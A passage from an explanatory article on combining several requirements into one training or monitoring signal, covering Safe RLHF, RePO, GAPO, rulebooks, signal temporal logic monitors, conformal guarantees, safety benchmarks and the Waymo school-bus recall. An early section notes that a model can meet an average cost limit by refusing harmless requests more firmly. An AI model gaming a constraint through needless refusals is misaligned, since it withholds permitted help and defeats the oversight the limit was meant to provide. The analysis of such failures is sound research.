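For school mathematics, the same researchers reversed the usual arrangement by rewarding short answers and making correctness one of the limits. A model with 7 billion parameters got 88.7 per cent of problems right, using 257 tokens on average. When trained with GDPO instead of limits, it got 76.8 per cent right, using 127 tokens. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar scheme to train robots, on the grounds that results with a fixed safety penalty depend too much on the penalty's weight.

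### Safe answers that pay for unsafe ones

Dai and colleagues originally wanted the cost to be at or below zero for every answer to every prompt. They judged this too hard for reinforcement learning and limited the average instead. This again allows compensation, now between prompts, because a cost above zero on one prompt can be offset by costs below zero on others.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. One answer has a cost of −10 and the other 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though the second answer is unsafe. A model can lower its average cost by refusing harmless requests more firmly.

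This happened when Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, applied Safe RLHF to a version of Mistral-7B whose average cost was already −1.78, even though 31 per cent of its answers were harmful. Training raised the helpfulness score from 2.33 to 5.02, but 32 per cent of the answers were harmful afterwards. The researchers suspect that λ fell quickly because the model was already within its cost limit, which is when the formula lowers λ.

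Peng and colleagues replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe answer counts as zero and has nothing to lend. In the two-prompt example the average becomes 2.5, and the pressure continues. Their algorithm, *rectified policy optimisation* (RePO), works as follows:

1. Sample answers and sort them into safe (C ≤ 0) and unsafe.
2. Train on the safe answers for helpfulness alone.
3. Train on the unsafe answers for helpfulness minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ.
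4. Raise λ in proportion to the average of max(C, 0), up to a fixed ceiling.

Here λ never falls, so the model cannot earn back a lighter penalty. The table shows results for Alpaca-7B.

| Model | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

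The two trained models have similar average costs, but Safe RLHF gave more than twice as many unsafe answers, according to the cost model. RePO looks less safe in the last column, where GPT-4 graded answers to a largely different set of prompts and rated 28 per cent of RePO's unsafe. The 96 per cent comes from the same kind of cost model that supplied the training signal. The Safe RLHF model in this table was also a public release, so the two models may differ in more than the rectified cost. However, RePO won by a similar margin when Peng and colleagues trained both methods on Llama3.2-3B.

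RePO still averages costs across answers, so one answer with a cost of 5 counts the same as five answers with a cost of 1. Its penalty is also finite. If the ceiling on λ is 4, an answer with a cost of 0.5 loses at most 2 points, and a gain of more than 2 points in helpfulness outweighs the penalty.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) limits the worst cases by updating λ from the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. The method had the lowest cost on 7 of 10 simulated control tasks, though it also changed other parts of the algorithm.

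Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. They sort both sets of costs from lowest to highest, add up the gaps wherever the new model's cost is lower, and require the sum to exceed a threshold. They report answers that are less harmful than Safe RLHF's and similarly helpful, including on a benchmark outside the training data.

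However, their formula adds zero, rather than subtracting, wherever the new model is *worse* than the reference model. Suppose nine of the reference model's ten answers score 0 and one scores 5, where higher is worse. A new model with nine answers at −2 and one at 20 gets a sum of 1.8 and passes any threshold below that, even though its worst answer scores four times as high as the reference model's. The researchers also offer a version that weights different parts of the distribution. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth would fail this model.

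None of this has replaced the plain average. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still described Dai and colleagues' limit on average cost as the standard objective for constrained training of language models.

### Ranking the requirements

Some designers don't want any exchange rate between requirements, whether they pick it or an algorithm does. They can rank the requirements and use a lower one only to choose between options that are equal on every higher one. The method is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words this way.

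Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a flexible version for the self-driving company nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A *rule* gives every trajectory of the car a violation score, which is zero if the car obeys the rule. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities between some of them. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.

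For example, a rulebook might put "do not hit anyone" above both "stay in lane" and "do not brake sharply", and leave those two unranked. Under this rulebook, swerving out of the lane to miss a cyclist is better than staying in lane and hitting the cyclist. If swerving and braking sharply would both avoid the cyclist, the rulebook leaves them unranked, which a reward function cannot do. Before the car can act, though, the engineers have to rank the two rules or let the planner pick.

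Rulebooks are also easy to extend. Censi and colleagues show that adding a priority between unranked rules, or a new rule below all the others, never reverses an existing preference. With a weighted sum, any new term can reverse old decisions. The paper supports the method with mathematics, worked traffic scenarios and the company's use of it, but reports no measured comparison with other methods.

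In a strict ranking, a lower-priority requirement matters only when two runs tie on every requirement above it, and exact ties between real numbers almost never happen. If the warehouse robot's first priority is its distance margin, a run with a margin of 0.11 beats one with 0.10, however late its delivery is. Nearly every comparison therefore depends on the distance margin alone, and the robot learns to stay as far from people as it can and deliver nothing.

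Violation scores help only when the robot can be sure of obeying the rule. Every run that keeps two metres away then scores zero, and the robot can use the next rule to choose among those runs. But a learning robot has to estimate each action's average violation under uncertainty. It might estimate 0.0012 for one action and 0.0013 for another, and it would then choose the first because of a difference that is probably noise.

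In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) rank the requirements by priority and allow some *slack* in meeting the higher ones. One of their algorithms estimates the long-run value of every action for each requirement. It keeps the actions within a small amount τ of the best on the first requirement, then from those keeps the ones within τ of the best on the second, and so on. Another turns each higher-priority requirement into a constraint, set just below the best level the policy can reach, and enforces it with Lagrange multipliers. They proved that their algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies under suitable conditions. In simulated safety tasks, the algorithms were broadly competitive with methods designed for constrained problems.

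Slack brings back a trade-off, with τ as its price. It can also add up over a run, since 100 actions that each give up 0.01 of expected safety can give up 1 in total. And it makes choices depend on what else is available. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the robot can choose between these routes:

| Route | Distance margin | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.18 | 0.1 |

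With all three routes open, the cut-off on distance is 0.13, which rules out X, and the robot takes Y. If somebody blocks Z, the best distance margin falls to 0.14, which brings X back within the slack. Closing the most cautious route therefore makes the robot switch from Y to the less cautious X, even though Y is still open. An engineer reading the logs might find that hard to explain.

### Updates that harm no requirement

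A designer who has neither set limits on the requirements nor ranked them can still look for changes that improve them all. Each requirement has its own gradient, the direction in parameter space that improves it fastest. If some direction improves every requirement, the training algorithm can follow it without the designer having to decide which requirement matters more.

The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm*, which Désidéri published in 2012, finds such a direction. Among all weighted averages of the gradients, it picks the shortest:

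$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m}\ \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i\Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Suppose a network has two parameters, with gradients of (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety. Equal weights give the direction (1.5, 0.5), which improves helpfulness at a rate of 6 and makes safety worse at a rate of 1. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients puts 23 per cent of the weight on helpfulness and gives (0.15, 0.77), which improves both at a rate of 0.62.

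Li and colleagues point out that equal rates are not always desirable. If safety is nearly as good as it can get, its gradient is short, which slows improvement on every other score. Their method, *gradient-adaptive policy optimisation* (GAPO), divides each gradient by its length before solving the same problem. In the example, helpfulness then improves 2.8 times as fast as safety, which is the ratio of the two original lengths. Dividing by length also makes the direction independent of the units of each score. A variant divides by the squared length, so its direction depends on the units again.

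They trained the same version of Mistral-7B as before and scored its answers with the two models that had supplied the training signal.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
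| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

GAPO beats Safe RLHF and plain multiple-gradient descent on both scores. It doesn't beat either single-purpose model at that model's own purpose, and 16 per cent of its answers are still harmful. Li and colleagues call it the best overall because it has the highest average of the two scores, which gives them equal weight. A developer who needs 99 per cent harmless answers would rank the models differently.

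The guarantee that an update harms no requirement is also narrower than it sounds. It covers only the average over a batch, so the answer to one prompt can get worse while another improves, and it holds only for small steps. To save memory, Li and colleagues compute the weights from only the network's last layer, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the other layers. Training can stop at any point where no direction improves every requirement. There are many such points, and which one the model reaches depends on where it started.

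*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the user influence that outcome. Its method, RACO, uses no reward models and learns directly from pairs of answers, with one set of preferences per objective. Conflicts are common in such data. In a collection of Reddit summaries, people preferred the longer summary in 60 per cent of pairs, so quality and brevity conflicted in those pairs.

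RACO starts from the sum of the gradients, weighted by the user's weights, and searches within a fixed distance of it for a correction that helps whichever objective would improve least. The correction could otherwise favour an objective the user had given little weight, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for it. In summarisation with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the plain weighted sum generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both.

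The safety results are weaker. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, GPT-5.1 preferred RACO's answers in all eight comparisons with two rival methods across four models, with win rates of 53 to 77 per cent. With equal weights, RACO won five of the eight. The percentages all match counts out of 83 prompts, so anything between about 40 and 60 per cent could be chance. Chen and colleagues also prove that RACO ends where the gradient of the user's weighted sum is zero. Plain training on that sum stops under the same condition, so RACO changes the path training takes and perhaps which of several stopping points the model reaches.

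In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan (2026) sorts the items of medical rubrics into five classes (completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality) and trains on one class at a time. On HealthBench, this beat training on a weighted sum at all four model sizes.

| Model | Weighted sum | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
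| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Each training step also took about half the time or less. Lan's explanation is that adding scores averages out their differences. The variance among 16 answers to the same prompt was 0.10 for the sum and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. This explanation must be incomplete, because the paper's training formula divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales small and large spreads to the same size.

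Within each class, the method still uses a weighted sum, so several trivial accurate statements can offset one serious inaccuracy. While the model trains on completeness, the reward doesn't penalize a loss of accuracy. The order of the classes also matters, since searching for a good one raised the 4B model's score from 0.712 to as much as 0.746, with 30 per cent more training time. The search could repeat or skip classes, but over 15 stages it used each of the five exactly three times, which amounts to weighting them equally. These are HealthBench scores, which also rose in the earlier medical experiment while the answers became less appropriate, so the gains don't settle whether the answers improved.

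### Is one reward enough?

A debate about whether a single reward can ever be the right target underlies these methods. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. It treats reward as one number because one number can encode weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. In reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) argues that animals have several separate drives, that a single number makes it hard to adapt when priorities change, and that maximising it creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

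The best argument for combining the requirements into a single number is the five-axiom theorem by Bowling and colleagues, because anyone who rejects its conclusion must say which axiom fails.

A limit on unsafe answers can break the axiom of *independence*, which says that whatever stays the same under every option should not affect the choice. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model with at most 1 per cent unsafe answers. Model A has a helpfulness of 0.5 and no unsafe answers, while model B has 0.9 and 2 per cent, so the developer picks A. Now suppose that half of all users always get a model identical to A, and the developer chooses only what the other half get. With A, overall helpfulness is 0.5. With B, it is 0.7 with 1 per cent unsafe answers, which is within the limit, so the developer switches to B, although the first half get the same model either way. Strict priorities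 break *continuity*, which says that a small enough chance of a worse outcome can be worth taking for a gain.

A defender of the single reward can answer that nobody really holds such preferences. A robot that puts safety strictly first would never leave its dock, since every trip carries some risk. And few people believe that an unsafe-answer rate of 1.01 per cent is intolerable while 0.99 per cent is fine. On this view, limits and rankings are rough ways of writing down trade-offs that people haven't worked out.

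That is a good reply, but the critics' most practical point still holds. If people haven't worked out the trade-offs, the correct reward may exist but be unavailable when training starts. Gans uses economics to argue a related point. Under certain conditions, a system that learns calibrated predictions first and applies preferences afterwards does at least as well in every decision problem as one with the preferences built in, and training on one fixed weighting reduces flexibility if the objectives may change. Gans also shows that building the preferences in can be better if users find it hard to apply them to detailed predictions. A person with a quick medical question, for example, is unlikely to want to set a safety weight first.

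Several methods let a developer choose the trade-off between requirements after training. Li and colleagues trained four models with helpfulness weights from 0.2 to 0.8, so that a developer could choose among them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes an answer, so a developer can revise the trade-off without retraining.

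Somebody still has to choose a trade-off before the system acts. A developer with twenty policies on the Pareto front can deploy one, or write a rule that picks one for each user or situation. That rule and the twenty policies together are a single policy with one set of trade-offs. If users can adjust the trade-off themselves, whoever sets the limits of that adjustment decides how much safety a user can give up for helpfulness.

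## Monitoring and testing a combined signal

The person who approves a combined signal, or monitors it once the system is running, is often not the person who chose the trade-off. Many of the flaws described in earlier sections can be found with simple tests that require calculation but no training. The examples below apply these tests to the three warehouse runs, using two rules that fail in opposite ways, the minimum and the equal-weight average.

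### Tests before training

A good first test is to list pairs of profiles that the rule must never tie or put in the wrong order, then score both profiles in each pair. It is best to write the list before seeing the formula, because people easily find reasons for a ranking they have already seen.

| Required order | Reason | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C above A | A passes too close to a person | 0.1 and −0.2: right | 0.1 and 0.425: wrong |
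| C above B | C is better on all four | 0.1 and −0.2: right | 0.1 and −0.2: right |
| A above B | A is never worse and better on three | −0.2 and −0.2: tie | 0.425 and −0.2: right |

Each rule fails on one pair, but AGM gets all three right. The list should also contain a mild and a severe version of each serious failure, because a gate can give a near miss and a collision the same score. For a chatbot, it should pair a dangerous answer with a safe refusal, because multiplying helpfulness by safety can give both a score of zero.

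A team can then put the same profiles through the training algorithm's advantage formula. If the three runs form one group, GRPO with the minimum gives C an advantage of 1.15 and gives A and B −0.58 each. GDPO, which normalises each margin before adding, gives A 2.64, C 0.64 and B −3.28 before its final rescaling. GDPO would therefore train the robot to behave most like run A.

Next, change one margin at a time, in both directions, and see whether the score moves.

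| Change | Effect on minimum | Effect on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance down by 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Run A, any other margin down by 0.1 | 0 | −0.025 |
| Run B or C, any margin down by 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Run B or C, any margin up by 0.1 | 0 | +0.025 |

The zeros are cases of shadowing. A tester who only lowered margins, and only on runs B and C, would wrongly conclude that the minimum responds to everything.

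The average changes whenever a single margin changes, but by the same small amount whether or not the requirement has just failed. Lowering run C's distance margin from 0.1 to −0.1 breaks the distance requirement, yet the average only drops from 0.1 to 0.05 and stays positive. The tester should therefore also lower each margin from above zero to below zero and check that the score changes sign.

The last step is to repeat the tests with ten times as many requirements. Using ten copies of each margin would leave the average unchanged, so the 36 added requirements are ones the robot meets comfortably, say with margins of 0.5.

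| Run | Minimum of 4 | Minimum of 40 | Average of 4 | Average of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.425 | 0.493 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.430 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.460 |

Run B breaks four requirements and now averages 0.43. If the robot in run A had hit the person, its average would be only 0.02 lower, compared with 0.2 when there were four requirements. AGM still has the right sign, but run A's score shrinks to a tenth of its earlier size.

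The minimum becomes more sensitive to noise as requirements are added, though it isn't diluted. Suppose each margin has an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A run that meets four requirements by 0.1 each will score below zero 9 per cent of the time. With forty requirements met by the same margin, that rises to 60 per cent.

### What to log during training

A combined reward can rise while one requirement collapses, as accuracy did in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, so the log should track each requirement separately. It should also record the worst runs, because an average can hide them. Suppose nine runs have a distance margin of 0.3 and the tenth has 0.1, for an average of 0.28. If the nine improve to 0.5 and the tenth falls to −0.6, the average rises to 0.39, even though the robot came much too close to someone in the tenth run.

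Counting how often each pass/fail profile occurs shows which requirements the policy fails more often as it passes others more often. Here are invented counts for 100 runs from early in training and 100 from later.

| Profile | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance, on time | 60 | 70 |
| Keeps its distance, late | 30 | 5 |
| Too close, on time | 5 | 22 |
| Too close, late | 5 | 3 |

The average number of requirements met rises from 1.55 to 1.67, and even the share of runs that meet both requirements rises from 60 to 70 per cent. But the robot now comes too close to people in 25 runs instead of 10. The pattern to look for is a rising total, a falling pass rate on one requirement, and more runs in the profile that fails only that requirement. In a general improvement, the top row grows and the others shrink.

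With more requirements, rows are still needed in the log only for the profiles that occur, but a profile that never occurs may be possible. If 100 independent runs contain no collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a collision.

The advantages can give a warning before any pass rate falls. Suppose that in one group, the attempt with the highest advantage passed closest to people and the attempt with the lowest stayed furthest away. The update then makes close passes more likely, even if every attempt was within the limit. This pattern may occur by chance in one group, but if advantages and distance margins stay negatively correlated over many groups, training is working against the distance requirement.

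### Scoring an unfinished run

A monitor on a working robot has to score a run before it ends. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) does this with two numbers, the lowest and the highest robustness that the finished run could still have. The monitor fills in each measurement still to come with the worst possible value to get the lower number, and with the best possible value to get the higher one. It then applies the usual minimums and maximums.

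In the five-step run from the section on the minimum, the robot had to stay at least two metres from people throughout and come within a metre of its dock at some point. If both distances can range from 0 to 10 metres, the monitor's bounds change as follows.

| After step | Distance from people | Reaching the dock | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2.0 | −5.0 to 1 | −5.0 to 1 |
| 1 | −2 to 1.1 | −3.2 to 1 | −3.2 to 1 |
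| 2 | −2 to 0.5 | −1.4 to 1 | −2 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 1 | −2 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The robot is certain to meet a requirement once the lower bound is above zero, and certain to break it once the upper bound is below zero. The docking requirement is settled at step 3, but the robot could still come too close to someone at step 4, so the monitor cannot yet decide the whole formula. If the robot had passed 1.6 metres from a person at step 1, the upper bound would have dropped to −0.4 and the monitor could have raised the alarm at once.

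Deshmukh and colleagues also used the method to stop simulations as soon as the verdict was certain. In most of their experiments this saved 10 to 20 per cent of the simulation time, and the monitor added less than 1 per cent.

The monitor has to compute the bounds for each requirement before it can compute the last column, so keeping the breakdown costs only storage.

The breakdown is still not enough after a first violation, because the bounds can only tighten. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that must stay below a speed of 10 for 100 time units. The vehicle breaks the limit at time 20, is 5 over at time 30, is back within the limit at 35, and speeds again from 40 to 45. The standard monitor's upper bound reaches −5 at time 30 and stays there, so it shows neither the recovery nor the second violation.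 The paper's monitor instead checks at each instant whether the latest measurement contributes to a violation, and how far it is from doing so. It reports both violations without significantly increasing monitoring time.

### Finding the requirement and the instant

*Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* (Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues, 2022) points out that most tools that check recorded runs return only yes or no. Engineers then search the recording by hand, which is slow and error-prone.

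Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, trace a robustness score to its *critical time point*, the instant that set it. The procedure works through the formula from the outside in:

1. At an "and", follow the part with the lower score.
2. At an "always", go to the instant where the formula inside it scores lowest.
3. At an "eventually", go to the instant where the formula inside it scores highest.
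4. At a "not", continue with the formula inside it.
5. At a comparison such as d ≥ 2, stop and report the instant.

Recording the comparison where the search stopped also identifies the requirement. In the five-step run, the dock requirement scores 0.3 and the distance requirement 0.5, so the search follows the dock requirement, which has the lower score. The "eventually" operator then leads the search to step 3, where the robot was 0.7 metres from the dock. In the version where a visitor walks up to the docked robot, the search ends at the distance requirement at step 4.

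The search has to continue to the innermost comparison. One of their examples requires a signal x to be at least zero at some point between one and three time units after every instant from 0 to 10. The "always" has its lowest score at time 2, but that score comes from the value of x at time 3. Slightly lowering x at time 3 reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54.

A language model used the method to search for inputs that make a simulated system fail. After each attempt, the model received the score, the critical time and the signal's value at that time. Compared with specialised search tools, it ranked first on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, including two ties, but found no counterexample for four others. Of the prompts compared, the one with critical times did best overall.

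Ties are a problem for an overseer. If two requirements have the same score, the method selects the one that comes first in the formula. Runs A and B both score −0.2, and if the distance requirement comes first, the method attributes both violations to distance, although run B breaks all four requirements. Zhang and colleagues instead use a *violation epoch*, which lists every broken comparison that contributes to the violation and when it occurred. For run B, it would include all four requirements. In related work from 2015, Ferrère, Maler and Ničković looked for small parts of a recorded run that are enough to explain the violation.

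Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that critical times would need rethinking for smooth or averaged scores, where no single instant determines the result. An average can instead be broken down easily by listing what each requirement contributes. Run A's 0.425 is the sum of −0.05 from distance, 0.15 from speed, 0.2 from battery and 0.125 from arrival time.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

A monitor can also predict the rest of a run and score the prediction. *Conformal prediction* puts a guarantee on that score by using the predictor's errors on earlier runs. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) take runs that the predictor was not trained on and subtract each run's actual robustness from its predicted robustness. With 99 such runs and an allowed error rate of 5 per cent, they sort the differences from lowest to highest and call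 the 95th one C. If C is 0.15 and a new run has a predicted robustness of 0.2, its actual robustness is guaranteed, at that error rate, to be at least 0.05.

When the score is the minimum of several margins, any lower bound on the score also applies to every margin, so a positive lower bound means every requirement is met. An average with the same lower bound could still include a badly violated requirement.

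The guarantee has other limits even with the minimum. The operator can't tell from a floor of −0.1 which requirement is in danger. The errors may also all involve one requirement or one kind of situation. If 5 per cent of the robot's runs go through crowded aisles, the prediction could be too optimistic on every one of them without breaking the guarantee. The 5 per cent error allowance is also a share of all runs, so if the monitor clears only half of them, up to 10 per cent of the cleared runs could still break a requirement.

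Lindemann and colleagues also offer an indirect method, which puts a guaranteed range around the prediction at each future time step and then finds the worst score within those ranges. This lets an engineer see which part of the formula might fail. To keep the overall error rate at 5 per cent, the method divides it among the steps. In a flight simulator, where an F-16 had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, each step's share was 0.025 per cent. At that rate the method needs at least 3,999 earlier runs to give any finite range, compared with 19 for the direct method. The researchers had 5,680. The indirect method gave more cautious scores than the direct method, whose floor held in 96 of 100 test flights. For a simulated car, they had only 200 earlier runs and tried only the direct method.

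A designer could also apply the direct method to each requirement separately. With twenty requirements, each would get an error rate of 0.25 per cent and need at least 399 earlier runs, far fewer than dividing the error rate among all the instants would require.

### Twenty alarms or one

The best argument for monitoring one combined number is that false alarms from separate monitors add up. If each of twenty independent alarms goes off wrongly in 1 per cent of checks, at least one will go off wrongly in about 18 per cent of checks (1 − 0.99²⁰). An operator who gets that many false alarms will probably start ignoring all the alarms.

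Taking the minimum doesn't reduce false alarms by itself, because the minimum drops below zero whenever any margin does. The designer also has to move the threshold. One common correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of alarms, so that each goes off wrongly in only 0.05 per cent of checks. The alarms then miss more real faults, however.

The table compares the options for twenty margins with independent, normally distributed errors. Fault sizes are in standard deviations of those errors, and the last two columns give the chance that the monitor raises any alarm.

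| Monitor | False alarms | One margin falls by 3 | All twenty fall by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty alarms at 1 per cent each | 18% | 79% | 86% |
| Twenty alarms at 0.05 per cent each | 1% | 39% | 20% |
| One alarm on the average, at 1 per cent | 1% | 5% | 98% |

The average is excellent for detecting a small drift in every requirement, such as general wear, but nearly useless for detecting a large fault in one. A single alarm on the lowest margin, with its threshold set to give 1 per cent false alarms, performs as well as twenty separate alarms with corrected thresholds. It performs better if the errors tend to occur together, perhaps because one sensor feeds several margins. The designer can set its threshold from records of normal operation, which already reflect this overlap, whereas dividing the 1 per cent by twenty allows for the worst case. If all twenty errors were identical, the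 single alarm would catch 75 per cent of the large faults, compared with 39 per cent for the twenty alarms.

Attaching the breakdown to that number adds no false alarms as long as the operator opens it only after an alarm, to see which requirement to deal with. But if the number is an average, it would raise no alarm in 95 per cent of the checks where one margin had fallen by 3, and the operator would not open the breakdown.

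The designer doesn't have to treat all requirements equally. If the distance alarm gets half of the 1 per cent and the other nineteen share the rest, the distance alarm catches 66 per cent of large faults in its own margin, up from 39, while each of the others drops to 32 per cent. This is worthwhile if a distance failure can injure someone and other failures mostly cause delays. For most systems, the sensible arrangement is a separate alarm for each of the few most important requirements and one combined alarm, with a breakdown, for the rest.

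### Safety scores that cover many categories

Published safety scores for AI systems are combined signals too, usually averages. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested each model on 25 prompts in each of ten categories. The best model scored 86.2 per cent overall. Across all the models, the average was 95.7 per cent on misinformation but 24.3 per cent on privacy and impersonation. With ten equal categories, a model could fail every prompt in one category and still score 90 per cent overall. Contreras works for the company behind the testing tool. The low privacy score may partly reflect a strict policy that bans any help with impersonating someone without verifiable consent.

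The choice of categories also matters. *Safety for Whom* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants of the kind built into smart glasses with 2,902 harmful requests, sorted by who would get hurt. Google's small Gemma 4 E4B model responded unsafely to 54.3 per cent of them overall, but to 62.9 per cent when the user was the one at risk and 47.8 per cent when it was a specific person outside the scene. A breakdown by type of harm alone would not have shown this difference.

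*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. Lower scores are better, and a system gets an overall "Good" if its score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system. Suppose there were ten hazards with equal numbers of prompts and equal reference scores. A system that matched the reference on nine hazards and scored five times as high as the reference on the tenth would have an overall ratio of 1.4, which is still "Good". The separate grade for the tenth hazard would show the problem.

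A good overall record can completely hide a failing category. In December 2025, the self-driving company Waymo announced a recall because its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer cited a record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

The fault came from a conflict between two requirements. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the cars had to stay stopped for a bus with flashing lights but also had to avoid blocking buses. A software release that reached most cars in mid-September changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because the software determined that they were blocking it.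 Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so the problem could not have been detected by counting injury crashes. The company's engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in a much narrower count, the number of cars passing buses with their stop arms out.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes one in Austin on January 12. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker a query about whether a school bus with active signals was present. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while students were boarding. The cause differed from the one in the recall, so even a count of illegal bus passings needs to be broken down by cause.

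In November 2026, the regulator began an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had fixed the defect. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix.
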